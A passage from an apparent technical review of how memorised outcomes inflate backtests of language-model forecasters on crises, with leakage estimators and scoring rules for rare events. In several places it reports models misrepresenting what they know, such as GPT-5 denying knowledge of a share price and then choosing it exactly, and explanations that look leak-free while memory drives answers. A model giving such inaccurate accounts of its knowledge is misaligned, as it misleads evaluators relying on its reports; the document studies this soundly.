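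The researchers ran this test for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version. All three models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed for all three indicators. The differences were especially noticeable around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. The figures for November 2008, for example, were growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. The models mostly interpreted these as the start of a recession when given the real date, but emphasized the risk of inflation more when the date was given as 2030.

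These failures are only limited evidence that the models used knowledge of the outcome. Anyone forecasting in November 2008 knew that a financial crisis was under way, but the researchers told the models to ignore everything after November 2005. Kimi-K2's explanations often referred to events between those dates, and the models rarely mentioned anything that happened after the forecast date. The models clearly did not follow the instruction, but they may have used knowledge of 2008 and not of 2009. Qwen3's growth forecasts also varied with the month in the prompt, although large differences remained when the researchers matched the months.

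Eliseev and Seleznev also point out that even if a model could set the outcome aside, it would still have read detailed accounts of the policies, speeches and mood of 2008. It will have no such background for a crisis after its training ends, so its backtested accuracy may overstate its future accuracy. Current search results can supply only part of that background.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

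The simplest way to try to stop a model from using remembered outcomes is to give it an instruction such as "use only information from before 2011." Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, asking whether US growth had exceeded 2.5% in each quarter. When the instruction appeared only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, the model was right 97.6% of the time up to 2010 and 98.0% afterward. For quarters after its real training cutoff, its accuracy was 40%.

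The result depended on where the instruction appeared. When the user's message included it, the model refused to answer most questions about later quarters and got about two thirds of the rest right. This doesn't show that the instruction worked, because Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a tester cannot tell from the answers alone whether a model has set its knowledge aside or is only acting as if it had. Their proof applies to bad forecasts as well as good ones.

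Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found that instructions changed GPT-5's claims about what it knew more than its accuracy. They asked multiple-choice questions about US economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date cut the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%, and guessing would have scored about 27%. In one case, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then chose the exact price from four options as its prediction.

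In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on Metaculus forecasting questions. By default, the models did much better on questions that resolved before their training cutoffs than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, which would include wars and policy reversals. Some of the gap could come from differences in question difficulty, but models with different cutoffs also scored differently on the same questions, which suggests that memory was involved.

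Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Models trained to reason at length produced explanations that were 98.8% free of later references, yet they had a larger remaining gap than the other models. An instruction takes almost no effort to add, but a tester shouldn't treat the resulting score as free of hindsight.

### Hiding names and dates

A tester can instead remove the details that would let a model recognize the event, but this is hard to do thoroughly. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in a company's remarks to investors, yet GPT-4o still identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. In the same kind of test, it recognized Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. A major crisis is probably even easier to recognize, since few countries have had a large investment bank fail during a housing slump.

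Masking has had some success in narrower tasks. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model forecast share returns better from anonymized headlines than from the originals, apparently because knowing the company distracted the model.

Masking removes useful information. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) notes that it can damage the meaning of a text and make the model more expensive to run. A good forecaster in 2008 would have used knowledge specific to the United States, its banks and its central bank. If a model does badly on the masked version, the tester can't tell whether it lacks skill or needed the missing details. Masking therefore works best for questions that depend mainly on a pattern in the data, such as whether a rising case count will keep rising.

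### Models trained only on older text

A model cannot have memorized the outcome of the 2008 financial crisis if its training text ends before then. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduced a family of such models, including one trained only on text available up to 1999. A tester could use that model for both 2008 and 2020 without any risk that it had memorized what happened. *DatedGPT* (2026) offers twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Those with cutoffs before 2020 could be used for the pandemic, but all twelve cutoffs are too late for the financial crisis.

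Date-limited models are small because developers have to assemble dated text and train a new model for every cutoff. Each DatedGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters, and Eliseev and Seleznev describe date-limited models as several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. Qian and colleagues found that models of this size handled the multiple-choice format poorly, often picking the first option. Even with a scoring method that avoided this problem, the models were right 25% to 30% of the time, close to chance, both before and after their cutoffs.

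Small models can be enough for tasks that mainly involve reading. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) used date-limited models to predict the next day's share returns from financial news. The results were comparable to those of state-of-the-art models, so later knowledge seemed to give little advantage in that task. But predicting whether a banking crisis will spread requires more reasoning than scoring a headline. If a date-limited model failed a test on the 2008 crisis, that would be little evidence of how a much larger model would have done.

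### Checking the date of each claim

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) introduces TimeSPEC, a system that checks the model's reasoning instead of its training. TimeSPEC drafts a forecast using date-filtered search and splits the explanation into single claims. It looks up when each claim first became public, discards any dated after the as-of date and searches again for replacements. It then writes a final forecast from the claims that passed.

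They also rerun the forecast with different sets of claims to measure how much each claim influenced it. Their leakage rate is the share of total influence that comes from late claims. If three claims have influences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second is late, the rate is 30%. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-35B, one of three models tested.

| Method | Leakage, questions before the training cutoff | Brier score, same questions | Leakage, questions after the cutoff |
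|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5.2% | 0.195 | 0.6% |
| Instruction and self-review | 1.6% | 0.201 | 0.5% |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1% | 0.146 | 16.7% |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 0.161 | 3.7% |

The model could not remember the outcomes of the questions in the last column, so nearly all of the 16.7% leakage there must have come from web pages that passed the date filter. TimeSPEC removed most of this leakage. Its Brier score on the older questions was 0.015 worse than that of search alone, but presumably some of the lost accuracy had come from leaked information.

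The method's main weakness is that it checks only what the model writes down. Li, Wang and colleagues found leaked knowledge behind explanations that contained no claims from after the forecast date. A model that remembers the crash could also justify a gloomy forecast for September 2008 by citing only the worrying facts from August. The model that writes TimeSPEC's final forecast receives only approved claims but still has its memory. TimeSPEC is therefore more convincing as a way to filter later information out of search results than as a way to keep the model from using what it remembers. It also requires many extra searches and model runs.

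*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes another approach, a test based on the probabilities a model assigns to the first word or symbol of its answer. The test requires no retraining, but it only detects leakage and doesn't remove it. A tester who accepts some leakage still has to estimate how much it inflates the score.

### Using only events after the cutoff

The most reliable way to exclude memory is to test a model on events that happened after its training ended, but that date can be hard to establish. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, normally responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When they put a November cutoff in the prompt, it gave the correct date. The answer could have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a visit. They still recommend leaving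 a few months' margin after the stated cutoff or using only events after the model's release.

Qian and colleagues estimated models' knowledge cutoffs by finding when their accuracy on dated facts fell toward chance. GPT-5's estimated cutoff was the third quarter of 2024, which matched the date its developer stated. Llama-3.3-70B's cutoff seemed to be mid-2021, although its stated cutoff was December 2023. The questions covered only US financial facts, so Llama may still recall Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine even if it can't recall exchange rates from that time. It would therefore be risky to treat a backtest of Llama on the invasion as clean.

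The stricter rule, which allows only events after a model's release, can exclude an entire episode. GPT-5's stated cutoff is before the tariff shock of April 2025, but OpenAI released the model that August, so the stricter rule excludes the shock. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and can be tested on the shock under either rule, but by late 2026 few people would choose it as a forecaster. Comparing several models is harder still, because the events must come after the latest of their cutoffs.

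If shocks on the scale of 2008 and 2020 happen about once a decade, there is only about a 5% chance that one has occurred in the six months since a model's training ended. Smaller crises are more common, but a few months will rarely contain more than one or two.

Some researchers run a large backtest on older events and use a few recent ones to check for memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that this check is too weak. Suppose a model is right on 75% of 1,000 older questions and 60% of 20 recent ones. The gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, so either chance or memory could explain all of it. Recent questions from a single crisis would be even weaker evidence. To get many crises that no model has read about, a tester has to wait years or build simulated worlds.

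## Measuring how much leaked knowledge inflates a crisis score

A tester could backtest a model on old crises instead of waiting for new ones, then correct the score for what the model remembers. This requires estimating the inflation, which is how much worse the model would have scored without leakage. Testers usually compare scores from before and after the training cutoff, because memorized outcomes can help only before it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison can indicate leakage where there is none. They propose two replacements and derive a formula for where leakage does the most damage.

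### Why scores fall after the cutoff without any leakage

A backtest score reflects skill, leakage and recency. Recency is legitimate knowledge that depends on how close a question is to the training cutoff. A model whose training ended in December 2025 has current information for a question about January 2026. For a question about July, that information is stale, so the model's accuracy should be lower even if it has never memorized an outcome. Eliseev and Seleznev describe a similar problem, which they call context bias.

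Zhang and Stadie tested the usual check on five leading models, using market questions from ForecastBench. For each model, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff, so the model could not have memorized the answers. They scored each forecast by subtracting the model's Brier score from the crowd's, then compared scores on the older half of the questions with scores on the newer half.

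Four of the five models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the standard check would have wrongly concluded that all four had leaked knowledge. The fifth, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, but its questions covered five months. Over those same months, no model had a gap larger than 0.017. The gap depended on the length of the test period, as it would if recency were the cause.

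A wrong cutoff date could also produce such a gap. The shared five months don't rule this out, because a little training data from after the stated cutoff would mostly affect earlier questions. For GPT-5, at least, Qian and colleagues' independent estimate matched the stated cutoff.

### What scores alone cannot reveal

Zhang and Stadie prove that a tester cannot separate skill, recency and leakage using only forecasts, outcomes and dates, no matter how many questions the tester asks.

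Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff. Its honest score, the one it would have had without leakage, could in principle be anywhere from 0.10 to 1, because nobody observes it before the cutoff. If it were 1, leaked knowledge would have lowered the score by 0.90. Extra questions make the 0.10 more precise but do not narrow the range of possible honest scores. The proof assumes only that leakage helps on average before the cutoff and has no effect after it.

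Equal scores on both sides of the cutoff therefore don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage, because the older questions may have been harder and leakage may have made up the difference. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had already proved that it is impossible to tell from a model's answers whether it used its memory. Zhang and Stadie add recency as a separate complication and show that researchers can measure leakage if they have a suitable outside reference.

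### The inflation law

To work out where leakage matters most, Zhang and Stadie assume that it moves a forecast some fraction *w* of the way from the honest forecast to the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

This leaves a fraction (1 − w) of the honest error. The Brier score squares the error, so if the honest Brier score is *b*, the score with leakage is (1 − w)² × b. The saving is

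b − (1 − w)² × b = b × w(2 − w)

Leakage removes 51% of the honest score when w is 0.3 and 75% when w is 0.5, so a vague memory of what happened can improve a model's score a lot.

The saving also depends on b. Take an honest forecast of 5% for a crisis, with w at 0.3:

| | The crisis happens | The month stays calm |
|---|---|---|
| Honest Brier score (b) | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| Forecast with leakage | 33.5% | 3.5% |
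| Brier score with leakage | 0.442 | 0.001 |
| Saving | 0.460 | 0.001 |

For the forecaster described earlier, who says 5% in each of 100 months, five of which contain a crisis, the same w in every month would cut the average score from 0.048 to 0.023. The five crisis months would account for 95% of the improvement. A 33.5% forecast for a crisis month wouldn't look suspicious, and a reader would probably assume that a shrewd analyst had noticed the warning signs.

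If the law holds, leakage should be worst for famous crises, because they surprised people and so many people have written about them since. Zhang and Stadie did not test this inference on famous crises.

Some separate evidence suggests that coverage matters. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o recalled share prices better for prominent companies and recent periods. Its average error in recalling the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, was 6.7% for 1990–2023 but only 0.3% for 2015–2023. A backtest score for 2020 may therefore be more inflated than one for 2008.

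### Planting leaks in twin models

Zhang and Stadie tested the law by creating leakage themselves. They further trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text, mixed with news-style documents about forecasting questions that had resolved before April 2026. One copy, the treated twin, was trained on documents that stated the outcomes. The other was trained on the same documents with the outcomes removed, so both copies were exposed to information about recent events.

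The experiment covered 988 questions that the original model did not answer both correctly and confidently. The researchers randomly assigned each question a dose of 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. The difference between the twins' Brier scores was close to zero (−0.003) for questions with no documents. It rose with every increase in dose, to about 0.01 for one document, 0.04 for 16 and 0.063 for 64.

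The inflation was also concentrated on the harder questions, as the law predicts. At the highest dose, it was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The researchers predicted the inflation for each fifth using a single w per dose, which they estimated from how far the treated twin's forecasts had moved. The predictions were within the margin of error for four of the five groups at 16 documents and for three at 64 documents.

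The law was least accurate on the hardest questions, where it predicted too much score inflation. At 64 documents, w was about 0.5 for the easier questions but only 0.16 for the hardest fifth. In the crisis example, a w of 0.16 would still inflate the score by about 0.27.

Even that figure involves some extrapolation, because the results imply that the honest Brier score on the hardest fifth of questions averaged about 0.43, well below the 0.90 for a 5% forecast of a crisis that happened. If w keeps falling as questions get harder, the leak could lower the score by less than 0.27. It could also lower the score by more, because people have written far more than 64 documents about 2008.

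The researchers trained the twins only briefly, but models trained from scratch show evidence of the same effect. Zhang and Stadie reanalyzed the Hubble models, whose developers had inserted benchmark questions and answers into the training text. Inserting sixteen copies of a question raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

### When memory is wrong

The law assumes that leaked knowledge always pulls a forecast toward the truth, but real models also recall some outcomes incorrectly. The experiment with the twins could not test this assumption because the planted documents all gave the correct outcome.

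Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four leading models to recall the outcomes of 1,300 Polymarket questions from 2023 and 2024. They then checked whether a model's memory of the ten past questions most similar to a new one predicted its error on the new one. For each of the ten that the model remembered wrongly, its Brier score on the new question was about 0.02 worse than if it had remembered the outcome but got some details wrong. For each one it didn't remember at all, the score was only about 0.007 worse. These are correlations, and Bhaskara and colleagues note that patchy training data could cause both the false memories and the bad forecasts.

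False memories could matter most for near misses. If a false memory places a crisis in a calm month and w is 0.3, the model's forecast rises from 5% to 33.5% and its Brier score worsens from 0.0025 to 0.112. A backtest could therefore understate a model's skill in some episodes and overstate it in others. The estimators below measure the net effect.

### The jump at a known cutoff

One way to measure leakage is to look for a sudden change in errors at the training cutoff. Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.10 for questions that resolved just before the cutoff and 0.15 for those that resolved just after. If accuracy without leakage would change smoothly over time, recency can't explain a sudden jump, so the 0.05 difference is due to leakage. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

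The method worked reasonably well on the twins. The treated twin's errors jumped by 0.052 at the April 2026 cutoff, while the other twin's rose by an insignificant 0.012. At a false cutoff 120 days earlier, where there should be no jump, the estimate was −0.014.

But the jump was about twice the true inflation of 0.024. Since 83% of the planted outcomes were No, the treated twin had also become more likely to answer No to any question. This barely affected its score on the older questions, where few answers were Yes, but worsened it by 0.028 on the newer ones, where 36% were. A model trained on many accounts of crises might similarly predict them too often. A jump therefore reflects side effects of leakage as well as remembered answers.

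Other influences make the jump too small. Some outcomes after the cutoff are practically settled before it, such as an election with a decisive lead in the polls, so a model can predict them correctly without leaked knowledge. Events just before the cutoff may also be missing from the training data, because people had not yet written much about them.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* also compares a language model's forecasts before and after its cutoff, in this case forecasts of company investment. The forecasts remained useful after the cutoff, which is evidence of some real skill. Before the cutoff, they were stronger where the model seemed to recall the company and quarter. This difference was no longer significant after the cutoff, but the test was weak because the model showed almost no sign of recalling the later quarters.

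The jump measures leakage only at the cutoff, which is its main limitation for crisis backtests. A jump in December 2025 is weak evidence of how well the model recalls 2008. Extending the estimate backward requires an assumption about how accuracy without leakage changes over time. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on coding problems, the correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.105 to +0.172, depending on the curve and period they chose.

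### Comparison with a clean control model

The second estimator can measure leakage over a whole period. It compares the tested model with a control model that has not memorized any of the outcomes. Both models forecast the same questions, some from before the tested model's cutoff and some from after.

| Average Brier score | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
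| Clean control | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

In this invented example, the control's rise of 0.02 reflects recency and any change in difficulty. The other 0.04 of the tested model's rise is leakage. Adding that 0.04 to the measured score of 0.08 gives a leakage-adjusted score of 0.12. The tester should publish the adjusted score with a confidence interval and the assumptions behind it. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

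The control does not have to be as accurate as the tested model, but three conditions have to hold:

- The control is clean on every question in the test.
- The questions before and after the cutoff are comparable, or the tester has adjusted for the differences.
- Without leakage, both models' accuracy would have changed by the same amount.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. An old or weak control may gain little from recency, so its scores change less and the method counts the tested model's larger gain from recency as leakage. Zhang and Stadie showed this by replacing a well-matched control, GPT-5, with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The estimate for Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055, though neither figure was significant. A control that benefits more from recency than the tested model will hide leakage instead. Testers can check for both problems by comparing the models' trends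 over months when neither could have memorized the outcomes.

A backtest of 2008 needs a control model whose training data ends before the crisis. The date-limited models described in the previous section can meet this condition, but they are small, and by 2026 one with a 2007 cutoff would be almost two decades out of date, so it would be a very weak control. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* makes the more modest claim that the accuracy of such models is a conservative lower bound on what is possible without leakage.

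Date-limited models are more useful when compared with each other. *DatedGPT* compares small models of the same kind with and without access to later text. In a test of predicting share returns, access to later text added 0.26 percentage points of return for each standard deviation of the model's signal. This is good evidence that leakage inflates results in finance, but a large model may have memorized much more.

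Forecasts published before the outcome are another clean control, because they can't contain leaked knowledge of it. ForecastBench's records of language model forecasts go back only to 2024.

Zhang and Stadie also tried to detect leakage by rewording each question several times and checking whether the model's average forecast still erred toward caution. The test can detect leakage but can't measure it, and it misses answers that the model has memorized perfectly. It also failed a stability check on real models.

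### Comparing two versions of the same model

A tester can sometimes avoid the correction by measuring the difference between forecasts instead of their accuracy. Stevanović (2026) did this in *Who Saw It Coming?* for the US inflation surge of 2021. Consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.9% that year, but in February the Congressional Budget Office had projected 1.9%. Stevanović asked Claude and ChatGPT to forecast inflation as an experienced economist and as a young one, using the data available on four dates. The experienced persona forecast higher inflation early on, and the gap narrowed as more data arrived.

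Both models' training data covered the events of 2021. Stevanović assumes that this leakage shifted the two personas' forecasts by the same amount, so it cancels out of the gap between them. Under Zhang and Stadie's law, it would not cancel completely. If the forecasts without leakage were 5% and 3%, the outcome was 7% and w was 0.5, the forecasts would become 6% and 5%, and the gap would halve. The experienced persona's forecast would still be higher as long as leakage had the same weight in both. The method can't measure how accurate either persona would have been without leakage.

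### Results for deployed models

Zhang and Stadie applied both estimators to deployed models. For the jump test, they compared four models with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose later cutoffs should not cause a jump at the dates tested. For the clean-control test, they compared five models with GPT-5 before and after July 2025. The last column gives the smallest inflation that each test had an 80% chance of detecting.

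| Test and model | Estimated inflation | 95% interval | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump: DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Jump: Kimi K2.6 | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
| Jump: GPT-5.4 | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 | 0.098 |
| Jump: GPT-5.5 | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |
| Control: Qwen3.5 | 0.020 | −0.063 to 0.074 | 0.098 |
| Control: Kimi K2.6 | −0.016 | −0.058 to 0.010 | 0.047 |
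| Control: DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.034 | −0.088 to 0.000 | 0.062 |
| Control: GLM-4.7 | −0.031 | −0.076 to −0.002 | 0.052 |
| Control: MiniMax-M3 | 0.000 | −0.039 to 0.026 | 0.046 |

None of these tests found significant inflation. Two of the estimates, for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, were significantly negative, which suggests GPT-5 was an imperfect control that overcorrected for recency. Qwen3.5's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so the model may have memorized outcomes from both before and after July 2025. The test would miss any leakage that was equal in both periods.

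The tests could also miss leakage that matters in practice. Even the most sensitive one could reliably detect only inflation of 0.046 or more. That is larger than both the effect of giving the treated twin 16 documents per question and the gap of about 0.041 between ordinary people and superforecasters on ForecastBench.

These tests are even less informative about crises. Suppose 2% of the questions concern crises, and leakage improves the score by 0.46 on each of them and by almost nothing on the rest. The average inflation would be about 0.009, far too small for any of these tests to detect, even though the model's crisis score would be badly wrong.

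The one positive finding came from Zhang and Stadie's comparison of GPT-5.5's backtested forecasts with forecasts that two older models from the same developer, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage over the older models dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). This design is more sensitive than the earlier jump test, in which the control models could have memorized some of the same outcomes and hidden part of the leakage.

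The finding is based on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. The researchers sometimes found jumps of up to 0.048 at dates when no model had a cutoff. The method can therefore produce false signals, though none of these was as large as the jump at GPT-5.5's cutoff. The result is reasonable evidence that leakage inflated GPT-5.5's scores near its cutoff, but it does not provide a correction for older events.

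The jump test can also detect leakage where there is good reason to expect it. Relative to models with later cutoffs, GPT-4o's success rate on dated programming problems fell by 9 percentage points at its own cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its own. Neither model showed a significant drop at the other dates tested.

### Correcting a crisis score without a reference

For most historical crises, a tester will have neither a nearby cutoff nor a well-matched control, but can still use the inflation law to calculate how much leakage it would take to change a conclusion. If w is the same for every crisis question, the score without leakage is the measured score divided by (1 − w)².

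Forecasters A and B, from the section on calm benchmarks, scored 0.60 and 0.30 on break questions. Here we assume that these are backtest scores and that only B could have memorized the outcomes.

| Assumed w for B | B's honest break score | B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 0.30 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| 0.42 | 0.89 | −0.29 |

B's lead disappears once w reaches about 0.29. In the twin experiment, w at 64 documents was 0.16 on the hardest questions and 0.42 overall, so the tester could not be confident that B is better. If B still led at a w of 0.42, the backtest would be much stronger evidence of skill. The twin experiment used one model and a small number of planted documents, so its values are only a rough guide to how much a larger model retains about a famous crisis.

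## Scoring forecasts of rare and extreme outcomes

A forecaster's score on a crisis can mislead even when no information has leaked. Most benchmarks report an average Brier score, which hardly changes when a forecaster gets better at predicting rare events.

### How base rates affect the Brier score

A forecaster who always states the correct base rate, b, has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for events that happen 50% of the time, 0.0475 at 5% and 0.0099 at 1%. A perfect forecaster would score zero, so these figures are also the largest possible improvements over the base-rate forecast.

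Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but has some skill on the coin flips.

| Forecaster | Coin-flip questions | Rare-event questions | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates only | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
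| Perfect on rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Some skill on coin flips | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

The forecaster that predicted every rare event ranks second. Another forecaster could match its average score by assigning a 72% probability to one side of each coin flip and being right 72% of the time.

The Brier score is also insensitive to differences between small probabilities. If an event's true probability is q and the forecast is f, the expected score is

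(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is unavoidable. The first, called the excess score, comes from the forecaster's error. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) point out in *ForecastBench-Sim* that when the forecast and the true probability are both between 0 and 5%, the excess is at most 0.0025. Forecasting 5% when the true probability is 0.1% therefore adds about as much to the score as giving a fair coin a 55% chance of heads. The first error is a fifty-fold overestimate, and would matter far more to someone pricing disaster insurance.

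The Brier score is still proper for rare events, so forecasters score best on average when they report the probabilities they believe. But questions near 50% will dominate any comparison that mixes them with rare events. Publishing a separate score for each range of base rates solves this, though distinguishing 1% from 0.1% requires a different scoring rule.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, or log score, depends only on p, the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred:

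log score = −ln(p)

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who was certain and right scores 0. Metaculus's head-to-head score for bots and professionals is 100 times the difference between two log scores.

| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Log score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.903 | 3.00 | 0.0025 | 0.051 |
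| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

If a rare event happens, a forecast of 0.1% gets a Brier score only 0.02 worse than a forecast of 1%, but a log score 2.3 worse. The Brier scores differ so little because both are close to the maximum of 1. For events with a true probability of 1%, a forecaster who always says 0.1% has an expected Brier score less than 1% worse than an accurate forecaster's, but an expected log score 25% worse.

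Because of this sensitivity, one event can decide a whole test. Suppose forecaster C beats D by 0.02 on each of 99 questions, a total lead of 1.98. The last question is about a crisis to which C gave a 0.1% chance and D gave 1%. The crisis happens, so C scores 2.3 worse than D on that question and finishes behind. If the true chance was 0.1%, D won by luck. A forecaster who gave the crisis a 0% chance would have an infinitely bad total score, however good its other answers.

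Testers often set a minimum probability to avoid infinite log scores. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a method for training language models to forecast, notes that the log score with such a floor is no longer proper, meaning that forecasters can sometimes score better on average by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the floor is 0.1%, so any lower probability given to the actual outcome is scored as 0.1%. Someone who believes an event has a 0.2% chance does better on average by saying 0%. This raises the penalty from 6.21 to 6.91 if the event happens, but reduces it to zero if the event doesn't. The same is true for any belief below about 0.27%.

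Lee, Merrill and colleagues limit forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, a step the Brier score doesn't require. This removes any advantage of forecasting 0% over 0.1%, but it also means that all forecasts below 0.1% get the same score.

Wrongly resolved questions are another problem. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for a system that used AI search to resolve questions. Suppose 2% of recorded answers are wrong at random. An event with a true probability of 0.1% will then appear to happen about 2.1% of the time. A forecaster who gives the true probability has an expected log score of 0.146, which is worse than the 0.102 for one who says 2.1%. Under the Brier score, the difference is only 0.0004.

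Paleka and colleagues also work out a case in which true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a share η of the answers is wrong, a forecaster can improve its expected log score by keeping its forecasts between 2η / (1 + 2η) and 1 / (1 + 2η). With 2% of answers wrong, the best range is about 4% to 96%. Crises may produce more disputed answers than calm periods, since people can disagree about whether a border raid counts as an invasion or a financial rescue counts as a default. Testers should therefore check by hand the questions that contribute most to any forecaster's log score.

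### Why good calibration is not enough

Paleka and colleagues use the election of a pope to show why calibration, or how closely probabilities match actual frequencies, is a poor way to rank forecasters. For each of 100 cardinals, two forecasters estimate the probability that he will be elected. The first gives every cardinal 1%. The second gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95.

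| Measure (lower is better) | 1% for everyone | Front-runners at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between forecast and frequency | 0 | 1 percentage point |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |
| Log score | 0.056 | 0.032 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated because exactly one in 100 cardinals wins. The second looks less well calibrated because one of the five front-runners won, a frequency of 20%, and none of the others did. The second forecaster, which had useful information, does better on both proper scores.

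Part of the gap in calibration comes from having only one election. Over many elections, the second forecaster might be perfectly calibrated too, but then calibration couldn't show which of the two was more useful. Likewise, someone who gives a 5% chance of a crisis every month may be perfectly calibrated without knowing which months are dangerous.

Calibration still matters to anyone who has to act on a stated probability. But good calibration on ordinary outcomes doesn't guarantee good calibration on extreme ones. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, propose two checks for outcomes above a high threshold:

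- **Occurrence:** whether outcomes exceed the threshold as often as the forecasts implied
- **Severity:** whether outcomes that exceed it do so by as much as the forecasts implied

Suppose a forecaster gives an average chance of 2% that a month will have more than 14 border clashes, but 4% of months do. The forecaster has underestimated how often such months occur. If the forecasts also implied that most of those months would have 15 or 16 clashes, but most had 20, the forecaster has underestimated severity too. Testers need to check both occurrence and severity. If a forecaster's probabilities for extreme outcomes are all ten times too small, the relative probabilities of different extremes are still right, so the forecaster can pass the severity check.

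Proper scores can't replace these checks. Allen and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Brehmer and Strokorb that no proper score can reliably separate the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, and they show that combining several scores doesn't help. Roughly, a forecast can be wrong about outcomes so rare that the error has almost no effect on the expected score. However, the checks need a good number of outcomes above the threshold, and a test with three crises won't have enough.

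### Scoring numerical forecasts

A question about whether clashes will exceed 14 resolves the same way for 15 clashes as for 60. Numerical questions avoid this, but benchmarks don't always score them well. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for language model agents, uses Brier and log scores for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but not for questions about quantities or timing. It counts a timing forecast as accurate only if it matches the exact period, so a forecast that is slightly late scores no better on accuracy than one that is years off.

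A better method is to ask for several quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is the number that the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding. The pinball loss scores each quantile separately. For a quantile level t (0.9 for the 90% quantile), a forecast x and an outcome y, the loss is

- t × (y − x) if the outcome is at or above the forecast
- (1 − t) × (x − y) if the outcome is below it

A forecast of the 90% quantile receives a penalty of 0.9 if it is one unit below the outcome and 0.1 if it is one unit above it. This asymmetry gives forecasters a reason to set the quantile where only one outcome in ten will be higher.

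The table scores a forecast of monthly clashes against a calm month with 11 clashes and a month with 17, the number in the first month after the break described earlier.

| Quantile | Forecast | Loss if there are 11 clashes | Loss if there are 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 9 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 75% | 11 | 0.00 | 4.50 |
| 90% | 13 | 0.20 | 3.60 |
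| Average | | 0.32 | 2.92 |

The CRPS measures the error of the whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome y will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The squared difference is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be at most z?", and the integral adds up these scores over every z. The CRPS also equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels, so doubling the averages in the table gives an approximate CRPS of 0.64 clashes for the calm month and 5.84 for the month with 17 clashes. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

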